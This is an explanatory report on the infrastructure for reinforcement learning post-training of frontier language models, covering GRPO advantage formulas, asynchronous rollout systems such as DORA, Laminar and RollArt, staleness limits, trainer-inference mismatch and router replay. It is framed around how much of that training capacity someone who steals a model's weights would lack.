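# Infrastructure for reinforcement learning post-training at frontier scale, and what stolen model weights leave out

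## How reinforcement learning continues a model's training, and what stolen weights leave out

Reinforcement learning post-training follows pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of existing text. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, credits reinforcement learning post-training with much of the skill of today's coding assistants.

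A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and knows the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers) can run the model. The weights contain the results of training but don't include the equipment that did the training. The question is whether a person, company or state that steals the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could continue training it at the scale of the leading developers without first rebuilding their equipment.

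### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next token of an existing text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

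Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers or records of an agent finishing a task. It gives the model a format to follow and a starting approach to the work. It is limited to tasks for which a person or another model has already produced a good answer.

Reinforcement learning drops that requirement, because someone only has to be able to recognise a good result. As Chen and colleagues point out, the dataset holds only prompts, and the training system has to produce the learning signal from the model's own attempts. A pretraining corpus is a set of files, but in reinforcement learning the model writes most of the text it learns from during training. That text becomes less useful as the model changes, so a copy of last month's attempts is a weak substitute for the system that produced them.

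### Once round the loop

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and software, surveyed 16 open-source training libraries in *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026). The survey divides one training step into seven phases. For example, the task might be to fix a bug in a program.

The software draws a batch of prompts from the prompt pool, the set of tasks available for training. An inference engine, the machines and software that run the model, generates several rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt, including every command the model issues and every result it gets back. Because the model will run code, each rollout needs its own sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine. The environment is the task the model attempts in the sandbox, along with its starting files, tools, rules and scoring method.

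When a rollout ends, a verifier scores it. In this example, the verifier would run the project's tests and return 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. An essay has no tests, so developers train a reward model to score it or have a language model judge it against written criteria. The software then turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others on the same prompt. The trainer, a second set of machines and software, uses the advantages to compute how each weight should change, and a component called the optimizer makes the change. The trainer then sends the new weights to the inference engine, and the next batch begins. Researchers call the model under training the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next token or action.

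In the simplest version, each phase waits for the previous one to finish. Large systems generate and train at the same time, which makes some of the training data stale. A token may come from a policy several updates older than the one being trained on it.

The basic training loop has hardly changed since 2024, but its scale has grown. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek trained a model of 7 billion parameters (individual weights) on answers of at most 1,024 tokens. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA allowed up to 131,072 tokens in reasoning training, 128 times as many, with 4,096 rollouts in each step. For agentic tasks, in which the model acts through tools, NVIDIA ran 16 rollouts on each of 64 prompts and allowed each rollout up to two hours.

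### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 is routine on a task the model nearly always solves but worth learning from on one it nearly always fails, so the trainer needs a baseline to compare it with. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets this baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict rewards and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and instead uses the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same prompt. This makes training more convenient for a holder of stolen weights, who needs one less large network.

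In its plainest form, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group mean:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If three of eight rollouts pass the tests, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and each failing one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The advantages add up to zero. The version that divides by the standard deviation, √(0.375 × 0.625) or about 0.484, gives 1.29 and −0.77. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the trainer makes all the tokens in the three successes more likely, including any pointless detours, and all the tokens in the five failures less likely. It also clips the update, so that a token stops affecting the weights once its probability has moved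 far enough in the favoured direction.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass / a failure, mean subtracted | Same, then divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.625 / −0.375 | 1.29 / −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / no failures | no signal |

Researchers disagree about whether to divide. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against it because division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO, which keeps only the subtraction. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's averaging over the length of each answer, which makes the penalty per token smaller when a wrong answer is long. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter.

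Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap between nearly decided and evenly split groups, but evenly split groups still change the weights more. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is itself the size of the update. Other things equal, a group split seven to one changes the weights about 66% as much as an evenly split one with division, and about 44% as much without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a textbook-style account, goes too far when it says the formula puts most weight on nearly decided prompts such as these. The claim holds for the lone failure in the table, at −2.65, but not for the group as a whole.

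A group in which all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, contributes nothing under either formula, so a prompt pool has to suit the model that trains on it. The lack of signal from these groups probably matters more than the divisor. In the experiments in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), prompts labelled unlearnable produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts, and dividing by the standard deviation did not explain the difference.

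Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, does not divide by the standard deviation. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every rollout in a group is equally correct, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences in behaviour. All of this is published, and a competent engineer can implement it in a few lines of code.

DeepSeek claims in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that, with a fixed and ordinary training procedure, better tasks and environments accounted for essentially all of its post-training gains. Because DeepSeek held the procedure fixed, it could not learn what a better one would have added. Still, this is a leading developer's account of where its effort went, and a copy of the weights would not include those tasks and environments.

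### What is in the weights and what is elsewhere

Most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to Kimi (2026), uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. This design saves computation, but anyone holding the weights still has to store every expert. At two bytes per parameter, K3's weights fill about 5.56 terabytes, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Training also requires storing gradients (the computed directions of change), the optimizer's records and intermediate results, which brings the total to tens of terabytes.

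Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces that load. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the trainer has far fewer numbers to update and very little to send to the inference engine. Hugging Face found that support for it was incomplete in the open libraries, and Cursor updated all the weights when it trained Composer 2. Even with LoRA, the model must still generate every rollout, and somebody must supply the tasks and the scoring.

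| Part of the loop | Where it is | In a deployed checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Weights | Yes |
| Inference engine and architecture definition | Code | No, though a thief may take them too |
| Trainer and weight transfer | Code | No |
| Optimizer records and full-precision weights | Saved training files | No |
| Prompt pool | Data | No |
| Environments | Data and code, partly under supplier contracts | No |
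| Sandboxes | Code, or a rented service | No |
| Verifiers | Code and test data | No |
| Reward models | Separate weights, or the policy itself | Sometimes |
| Specialist teacher models | Separate weights | No |
| Experts who write tasks and scoring criteria | Supplier contracts or staff | No |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and the copy that serves customers can differ from the one the trainer uses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an optimizer that keeps weights at 32-bit precision, while the inference engine runs on expert weights rounded to four bits. Someone who copied the deployed version would lack the finer digits. Missing those digits looks tolerable because DeepSeek's trainer also computed the model's outputs from rounded values, so a fresh 32-bit copy made from the four-bit weights should behave the same at the start, and the optimizer can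 rebuild its records.

The missing teacher models are a larger omission. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each with reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then trained a single student model to match their token probabilities on text the student had generated. The final checkpoint has absorbed much of the specialists' skill, but it doesn't include the specialists themselves or the tasks used to train them.

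For two items on the list, however, the weights may provide some of the capacity to rebuild what is missing. DeepSeek-V4 judges its own work when no program can check it, so whoever has the weights also has the judge, though not the scoring criteria that DeepSeek wrote for it. DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash to construct and check new training tasks, an ability the company calls far from perfect.

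### Running a model and improving it

Running stolen weights as they are requires the model's architecture, an inference engine and enough accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. Kimi recommends systems of 64 or more accelerators for K3. Whoever holds the weights can then use the model as it was when stolen, but without its developer's later improvements. They need the whole reinforcement learning loop to keep pace with the developer or train the model for their own tasks.

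Cursor lawfully built Composer 2 on *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an openly released model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor started with the model's weights, much as a thief would, then added a further round of pretraining on code, a short fine-tuning phase, and reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real sessions in its own product.

Other developers have published some of the infrastructure. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) reported that Moonshot released a communication library for mixture-of-experts models, a fast attention routine and a sandbox system along with K3's weights. None of the three is a set of training tasks.

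### Frontier scale, and what the thief is assumed to have

Frontier scale has no agreed definition. Figures that developers published in 2026 support a working definition of a model with at least half a trillion parameters, rollouts that can exceed 100,000 tokens, and on the order of 100,000 distinct environments. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, and K3 has five times as many. NVIDIA limited rollouts to 131,072 tokens, and DeepSeek found that raising the limit to a million still helped on the longest tasks. The best public figure for environments comes from Hugging Face, which credits the Chinese developer MiniMax with more than 100,000 "agent scaffolds and environments". That count includes scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, so the number of separate tasks is uncertain.

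Sandbox counts are much higher. DeepSeek reports demand for millions of sandboxes at once, and codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives 51 million for K3's agentic training. But every rollout needs at least one sandbox, so these figures reflect the number of attempts more than the number of tasks. The whole definition is also best treated as a minimum, since Kimi concedes that K3 trails the strongest closed models.

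This section assumes that the holder has one deployed checkpoint and perhaps the inference code, but none of the training code, environments or data. If the theft also included the optimizer's records, the holder could resume a run instead of starting a new one, which is a modest saving. Training code written for that exact architecture would save engineering time, and would save more the more the architecture differs from the open models that public frameworks support. Reward models and specialist teachers would give the holder ready-made sources of scores.

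If DeepSeek is right about where its gains came from, the environments and the prompt pool would matter most, but they would become less useful as the model improved. The model would pass all eight attempts at more of the stolen tasks, and when every attempt passes, the advantages are zero and the task provides no training signal. The holder would then need harder tasks, from its own staff and software or from suppliers willing to deal with it.

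## Generating rollouts and training at the same time

Harder tasks are of little use unless the holder can generate rollouts on them at a reasonable speed. Generating tens of thousands of tokens usually takes much longer than computing the weight update that follows, so a system that alternates between the two leaves expensive machines idle. Large developers avoid this by running both at once, which means that some of the training data comes from an older version of the model.

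### The cost of waiting for the slowest rollout

In a synchronous loop, the trainer must wait for every rollout in the batch. Hugging Face estimated the wait for a batch of 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, assuming that all 512 rollouts run to 32,000 tokens, or about 16 million tokens in total. An H100, one of NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common accelerators), generates about 1,200 tokens a second across all the rollouts it handles at once from a model with 32 billion parameters. One H100 would therefore need about 3.7 hours to generate the rollouts for a single training step. Eight would need about 28 minutes if the work divided perfectly.

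It doesn't divide perfectly, because some rollouts are far longer than others. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, describe a training system built at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops language models. At step 100 of a synchronous run, their longest rollout had 30,720 tokens and the average had 3,536. If all the rollouts start together, the share of generation time lost to waiting is

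(longest − mean) / longest = (30,720 − 3,536) / 30,720 ≈ 88.5%.

That figure somewhat overstates the loss, because an engine with prompts still in its queue can start another rollout whenever a short one ends. Once the queue is empty, the freed capacity goes unused.

Adding GPUs does little to speed up the last few rollouts. A model writes its tokens one after another, and for each token the GPU spends most of its time reading from memory. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU takes nearly as long per token with fewer than eight rollouts as with 64. A GPU with one long rollout left therefore wastes most of its capacity and finishes that rollout only slightly sooner than it would if it were also generating dozens of others.

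One shortcut is to start more rollouts than the trainer needs and discard the slowest. Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of their rollouts this way while training a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Discarding the slowest rollouts would also tilt training towards easy tasks. In the logs of Hu and colleagues, groups with a mixture of passes and failures, which give the strongest training signal, had longer rollouts on average than groups that nearly always passed.

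How much time can be saved depends on the task. Sheng and colleagues report that generation took up to 83.1% of the total time in reasoning tasks. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured 54% when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software. Training took another 23%, and starting the sandboxes took 15%.

### Separate machines and a buffer

The 16 open-source libraries in Hugging Face's survey largely converged on one solution, which is to divide the GPUs into two pools and put a buffer between them. One pool generates continuously while the other trains. A cycle goes like this:

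1. The inference engine generates rollouts with, say, version 7 of the weights.
2. Each finished rollout goes into the buffer with its score, a label giving the version, and the probability the engine assigned to each token.
3. Once the buffer holds enough rollouts, the trainer takes a batch and computes version 8. Meanwhile, the engine continues with version 7.
4. The trainer sends version 8 to the engine, which uses it from then on.

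Using the same GPUs for both jobs is simpler and takes fewer of them, but then the jobs have to take turns.

The size of the buffer limits how far generation can run ahead. Four of the surveyed libraries can prepare one batch in advance, nine use a queue with a fixed limit of two or more batches, and three can run with no limit. Working one batch ahead lets generation continue during training, but each batch still has to wait for its slowest rollout. A larger buffer lets the trainer use whichever rollouts have finished.

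Even with separate pools, one side usually waits for the other. Chen and colleagues gave generation 192 GPUs and training 64, and their trainer still waited 30% of the time. In a second run, on the open model GLM-5, they gave each side 128 GPUs and the trainer waited 74% of the time. This was partly because the tasks were poorly chosen. For 55% of the problems, on average, the model succeeded on every attempt, so those rollouts contributed nothing to training.

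### Moving the weights

Broadcasting new weights directly between GPUs takes 100 to 500 milliseconds for a model of around 7 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face. For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, a specialised transfer system takes 16 to 17 seconds on 256 GPUs. With LoRA, the transfer may be only about 50 megabytes.

The time it takes to transfer new weights depends on the network as well as the size of the model. Gao and colleagues moved the 61 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model between clusters in 9.4 seconds over a fast specialised network and 29.6 seconds over ordinary Ethernet. Their training system avoids most of this delay by placing the new weights in an intermediate store, where the engines can fetch them while other work continues. In their full experiment, the transfers would have added 157 seconds to a step without this overlap, but with it the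 engines waited 9.6 seconds to fetch the weights.

In *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, Jiang (2026), an engineer at the compute rental company Modal, proposes moving generation out of the training cluster. Jiang points out that the machines doing the training have to exchange data constantly, but separate inference engines need only the current weights and return only rollouts. The engines could therefore run wherever GPUs are free.

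The obstacle is sending hundreds of gigabytes across the internet after each update. Jiang's solution is to send only the values that changed, from which the engine could reconstruct the new version exactly. Most stored values stay the same because each update changes a weight by a tiny amount, and the engine stores weights at low precision, so rounding usually removes the change. Jiang cites a study in which about 99% of weights stored in 16 bits were identical from one step to the next.

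Jiang's figures for the saving, a reduction from 500 gigabytes to 500 megabytes, are illustrative, not measured. Jiang also assumes the Adam optimizer and leaves open whether the argument holds for Muon, a newer optimizer that some Chinese developers use. If the method works at frontier scale, a holder of stolen weights without one very large cluster could rent generation capacity in many places. Training would still need a tightly connected cluster, and every rented site would need its own copy of the weights.

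### When new weights arrive during a rollout

A long agentic rollout may still be running when the next version of the weights is ready. The simplest response is to drain the engine, which means it accepts no new prompts, finishes the rollouts in progress and then loads the new weights. Each rollout then comes from a single policy, but the engine can't load the new weights until the last rollout finishes.

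A second method is to abort and resume. The engine stops every rollout, keeps the tokens written so far, loads the new weights and continues from the same place. Engineers call this a partial rollout. Resuming takes extra time because the engine's KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text already processed, was computed with the old weights. The engine has to process the whole text again, which takes longer as the rollout grows.

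In agentic tasks, the system also has to preserve the sandbox when it interrupts a rollout. When Chen and colleagues used partial rollouts for software repair, the updated model had to continue from files that an earlier version had half edited. They suspect this contributed to the run's low success rate, although they didn't test it separately.

The third method is to continue in flight. The engine pauses for a few milliseconds between tokens to swap the weights, then resumes the rollout, so the rollout's early tokens come from an older policy than its later ones.

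Chen and colleagues trace in-flight updates to PipelineRL, an open-source system from the software company ServiceNow, and call it the de facto implementation in open-source training. Three months earlier, Hugging Face had called it an outlier because nearly all the other libraries paused generation in some way. The two accounts are consistent if Chen and colleagues mean the wider idea of overlapping generation and training within a limit on staleness. That idea is now common, but swapping weights between tokens is less common.

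AReaL, an open-source system from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, is the other common reference point. Sheng and colleagues tested a version that aborts and resumes rollouts at each update and uses a modified training objective to handle the resulting mixture of policies. According to Hugging Face, by March 2026 AReaL let running rollouts finish before loading new weights. A comparison with AReaL therefore means little without the version and settings.

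Overlapping generation and training predates both systems. Sheng and colleagues mention OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game with 57,200 rollout workers running for ten months. But its weights took up only megabytes, so they were easy to move.

### Staleness and how to limit it

A token's staleness is the number of weight updates since the policy version that generated it, so a token from version 7 is two versions stale when the trainer is updating version 9. Stale data is a problem because the basic update rule assumes that the current policy generated the training data. Developers have three main remedies, which they often combine.

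The trainer can drop any rollout older than a set limit. This is easy to implement, but it wastes the computation that went into the rollout, and long rollouts are the most likely to exceed the limit.

The developer can instead limit the buffer's size so that generation can't get more than a few batches ahead of training. This doesn't require a record for each rollout. However, Hugging Face warns that if the system also filters rollouts by result, those left in an apparently fresh batch may still come from a wide range of model versions.

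The remaining option is to keep the old data but reweight it. For each token, the trainer computes the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it:

ρ = p(now) / p(then)

Suppose the old policy chose a certain token in 20 of 100 attempts and the current policy would choose it in 30. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. Counting each of the 20 occurrences 1.5 times gives them the same total weight as the 30 that fresh data would have contained.

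The method becomes unreliable for tokens that used to be rare. If the probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.24, the ratio is 12, and two occurrences have to stand in for 24. An accident in either one could dominate the update. Truncation limits the ratio to a maximum, *c*:

truncated ρ = min(ρ, c)

Hugging Face reports that AReaL's optional correction uses a maximum of 5. The table applies that limit to three tokens from a successful rollout. The rollout's advantage is 0.625, as in the earlier example where three of eight attempts passed.

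| Probability then | Probability now | Ratio | Truncated at 5 | Truncated ratio × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 0.02 | 0.24 | 12 | 5 | 3.125, instead of 7.5 |

Truncation makes the training signal steadier but slightly wrong, since the two rare occurrences now count as 10 instead of 24. Correcting each token separately is also an approximation, because the current policy might have written different text before that token, and a ratio for the token alone can't account for that. Using the ratio also assumes that the engine and the trainer calculate the same probability from the same weights, which isn't quite true in practice.

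Upstage, a South Korean developer, combines several of these ideas to train a 250-billion-parameter model. According to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the system records which version of the model generated each token and accepts a rollout only if a large enough share of its tokens is fresh. It then excludes from the update any stale tokens and any whose importance ratio is too high or too low. This keeps much of a long rollout that a simpler rule would discard.

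### How much staleness is acceptable

Published staleness limits are hard to compare because developers count versions differently. Chen and colleagues allowed a staleness of 16 steps, each using 512 rollouts. Hu and colleagues tested limits of 1 and 3 versions, each covering 8,192 rollouts and 16 weight updates. Sixteen steps of 512 rollouts also make 8,192, so a limit of 16 in the first system allows about the same lag as a limit of 1 in the second.

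Hu and colleagues argue that a staleness of up to 3, as they count it, does almost no harm. In their logs, the pass rate was 58.9% for fresh rollouts and 55.6% for those one version old, and the gap disappears when they compare tasks of similar difficulty. This is weak evidence, because they defined difficulty by the pass rate itself, so rollouts in the same difficulty band will have similar pass rates almost regardless of staleness. The comparison also measures only how good the old rollouts were, not how training on them affected a model.

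Their training curves are more useful. Over 100 steps, runs with limits of 1 and 3 both stayed close to the synchronous run, but reward rose somewhat more slowly with a limit of 3. Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off on agentic tasks. Raising their limit above 1 shortened each step by a factor of at most 1.22, and with a limit of 2 the model took longer to reach a good score late in training.

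Whether asynchronous training is worthwhile overall seems to depend on the task and the implementation. On mathematics problems, Sheng and colleagues found that an ordinary synchronous system improved the model in less elapsed time than the existing asynchronous systems they tried. The asynchronous systems processed more tokens, but the model learned less from them. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the asynchronous systems outperformed the synchronous one. Agentic tasks have longer and less predictable delays, so an asynchronous system can save more waiting time.

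### DORA, Laminar and RollArt

DORA avoids mixing policies within a rollout by running several versions of the model at once. A long rollout finishes under the version that started it, while other GPUs begin new rollouts with the latest weights. As an old version's rollouts finish, a central program moves the remaining ones onto fewer GPUs and assigns the freed GPUs to the newest version. The KV caches can move with the rollouts, because each rollout continues under the same weights. Reusing the caches cut the average rollout time from 183 to 166 seconds. To limit staleness, the system does not retire the oldest version until all its rollouts have reached the trainer.

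Laminar, from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, also finishes each rollout under one version of the weights. The trainer passes new weights to a relay, a program that holds a copy in a machine's ordinary memory, and then resumes training. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the handoff interrupts training for 1.4 seconds. The first relay sends the weights along a chain to relays on the other machines, and each engine loads them when it is ready. About every five seconds, a manager program checks for engines with only a few long rollouts left and combines those rollouts on fewer engines, which raised generation speed by 26% in one test. Laminar has no fixed staleness limit, but the highest staleness that Sheng and colleagues observed was 4.

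RollArt, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses abort and resume. It pauses generation, loads the weights, rebuilds the caches and continues while the trainer works on the last batch. By default, it cancels any rollout that started more than one version ago. It also sends tasks with many short turns to GPUs with more computing power, and tasks with long stretches of writing to GPUs with faster memory.

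All three report large speed-ups, but each compares itself with something different.

| System | Model and machines | Compared with | Quantity measured | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 32 billion parameters, 128 GPUs | Synchronous loop in the same software | Tokens per second, whole loop | 2.12× |
| DORA | Same | Partial rollouts in the same software | Tokens per second, whole loop | 1.11× |
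| DORA | About 500 billion parameters, 4,096 accelerators | Tuned synchronous loop | Rollout stage only | 3.6× on mathematics and tool use, up to 6.2× on agentic tasks |
| Laminar | 7 to 72 billion parameters, up to 1,024 GPUs | verl, a synchronous library | Tokens per second, whole loop, mathematics | 2.56× on average, 5.49× at most |
| Laminar | Same | One batch ahead | Same | 1.98× on average, 4.09× at most |
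| Laminar | Same | AReaL | Same | 1.39× on average, 1.81× at most |
| RollArt | 32 billion parameters, 128 GPUs | Improved synchronous loop | Time per step | 2.05× |
| RollArt | Same | One batch ahead | Time per step | 1.35× |
| RollArt | Same | AReaL, rewritten in RollArt's software | Time per step | 1.31× |
| RollArt | Hundreds of billions of parameters, over 3,000 GPUs | RollArt before tuning | Time for the first 25 steps | 1.66× |

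DORA's 6.2× is the largest figure for a model near frontier scale, but it covers only generation. Hu and colleagues report a gain of two to four times for the whole loop in Meituan's production work. The gains over other asynchronous systems are much smaller. Some of RollArt's advantage over AReaL comes from matching tasks to hardware, which only RollArt did, rather than from asynchronous training. In a separate test, that matching alone cut step time by a factor of 1.12 to 1.37 compared with using one type of GPU.

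RollArt's largest run shows that the system works at scale, but not how a rival system would have performed. The run lasted a week with only one failure. Although five GPUs generated rollouts for every one that trained, the trainer sat idle for up to 62% of an iteration waiting for a batch. The longest iteration took an hour and a half.

### What is published and what a team must find by trial

The main designs are public, including how to separate the GPUs, transfer weights, handle interrupted rollouts and calculate the importance ratio. The code for PipelineRL, AReaL and verl is also available. Gao and colleagues describe Laminar as closed source but explain its method in detail in their paper. Laminar's implementation is about 11,000 lines of Python, and RollArt's is about 60,000 lines. A capable engineering team could write either, though making it reliable on thousands of GPUs would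 take longer.

The settings are harder to copy. Hu and colleagues list as a weakness of DORA that the staleness limit must be chosen by hand. Sheng and colleagues say the best limit is difficult to find, depends on the task, and can change during a run as the model's answers get longer or shorter. Hugging Face reports that open-instruct, a library from the research institute AI2, has a default limit of 1 but a production setting of 8. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* explains its rules for stale tokens but gives the thresholds only as symbols, without values.

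A team must also find the right division between generation and training. Gao and colleagues got their 1.66× improvement by adjusting that division and how the engine reused its cache. Chen and colleagues had direct help from the developers of several tools but worked out the asynchronous modes of one library mostly through trial and error.

A holder of stolen weights would have to do this tuning too. Stealing the original developer's settings would help, but those settings suit particular tasks and machines, and the holder's would probably differ. The holder could instead start with a synchronous loop. Going by Meituan's experience, the same training might then take two to four times as much machine time, or more if the holder's synchronous loop were less well tuned than Meituan's. That is a lot of extra machine time at frontier scale, but it wouldn't prevent the training.

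## Keeping the inference engine and the trainer in agreement

A synchronous loop avoids stale data, but its training data still doesn't quite match the model. The inference engine and the trainer are separate programs that assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. This trainer-inference mismatch distorts the weight updates and can ruin a run without an error message.

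### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps affects the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The engine and the trainer use different kernels (the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU), which add the same numbers in different orders.

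Even a single engine can give different results for the same prompt. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that a prompt's results depend on how many other prompts the GPU is processing at the time. This happens because kernels group their additions differently for different batch sizes.

Using different number formats in the engine and the trainer widens the gap between them. Developers often run the engine with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, because this speeds up generation, while the trainer works in 16 bits.

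In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference between the inference engine and the trainer can send a token through different experts. Songlin Jiang, a maintainer of the verl library, gives an example in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (2026). The engine scores two experts at 0.501 and 0.499 and uses the first, while the trainer scores them at 0.498 and 0.502 and uses the second. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one. In the ordinary model, the differences were about as small as rounding would produce. Most were also small in the mixture-of-experts model, but a few were very large, especially where the engine and trainer had chosen different experts in many layers.

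In agentic tasks, the trainer can also end up with different tokens from the ones the engine generated. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, converts the model's tokens into messages. If the trainer later converts the messages back, it may split the same text differently. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an open-source training system from the company RadixArk that avoids this by storing the engine's original tokens and passing them to the trainer.

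### How small differences add up

Engineers usually measure mismatch as a KL divergence, which is the average difference between the log probabilities that the engine and the trainer assign to the tokens the engine generates. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, an account of running and training that model with open-source software, gives a value of about 0.002. This means the trainer gives each generated token about 0.2% less probability than the engine did, on average.

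The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so the gaps in the logarithms add up:

engine's probability ÷ trainer's probability ≈ e^(0.002 × number of tokens)

For a typical rollout, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 1.2 after 100 tokens and 7.4 after 1,000. After 4,096 tokens, the limit in the K3 run, the factor is about 3,600. At NVIDIA's limit of 131,072 tokens, it would have more than 100 digits. A correction for the whole rollout would therefore be very unstable, and most developers correct each token separately.

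### Biased updates and silent failures

Suppose that tokens A and B are equally good ways to continue a promising answer, and that both lead to an average advantage of 0.5. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the engine generates A 60% of the time. Each rollout with A pushes A's score up, and each rollout with B pushes it down by the same amount. The average push on A is

0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.05

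The update makes A more likely only because the engine generated it more often. If the engine had generated each token half the time, the pushes would have cancelled. After a mistake, when the average advantage is negative, the same imbalance makes A less likely. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) call this effect drift in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The drift remains because advantages average zero over all the rollouts for a prompt, but not at each point within a rollout.

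Every number in this calculation is valid, so no error check fails. The damage may not look like a fault either, because small differences tend to appear as slow learning, plateaus or instability at high learning rates rather than as an immediate collapse, according to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026).

Other runs have failed quickly. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces collapses to a few tokens, or even a single token, in a rollout. The inference engine might give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it about 0.01. For the other tokens, the two probabilities differed by around 0.001 on average.

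*GLM-5* (2026) describes a problem with the component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. Some fast versions of the selection routine could select different tokens for the same input. With those versions, performance fell drastically after only a few training steps.

However, a rise in mismatch doesn't always identify the cause of a collapse in training. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, includes a run in which the average reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050. The model began to abandon its tools at step 17, but the correlation between the engine's and the trainer's probabilities didn't fall below 0.95 until step 21. The mismatch may have contributed to the collapse or resulted from it.

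### Replaying the choice of experts

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) set out router replay, a method in which the inference engine records its choice of experts for every token in every layer, and the trainer sends the token through the same experts. The trainer still calculates how much each expert should contribute, so training can continue to adjust the router.

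Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*, about the company's open-source library prime-rl, reports that router replay cut the KL divergence by a factor of ten. In *LEGO-RL*, the average difference per token fell by 60%, from 0.0062 to 0.0025. *Relax* (2026), about another training system, reports a 38% reduction. These results are closer than they look because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so a 60% cut in the difference would reduce the divergence by a factor of about six.

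Closer agreement doesn't guarantee a better model. In the *Relax* experiment, rewards followed the same path with and without replay. ZAYA1-8B's developers did benefit from replay, which let them use high learning rates that had previously been unstable. Their model sends each token to only one expert, so choosing a different expert replaces the entire expert contribution for that token.

The main overhead is moving the records. *Miles v0.1* gives their size as about 60 megabytes for a rollout of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token. Kimi K3 has 92 layers with experts and uses 16 experts per token in each, so by the same formula a rollout of 131,072 tokens would need about 770 megabytes, and a batch of 512 such rollouts nearly 400 gigabytes. Prime Intellect describes traffic of up to tens of gigabits per second, which overloaded its Python software until engineers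 rewrote its data handling. *Relax* reports that replay lengthened each training step by 32% in verl but by only 1.9% in the developers' own system.

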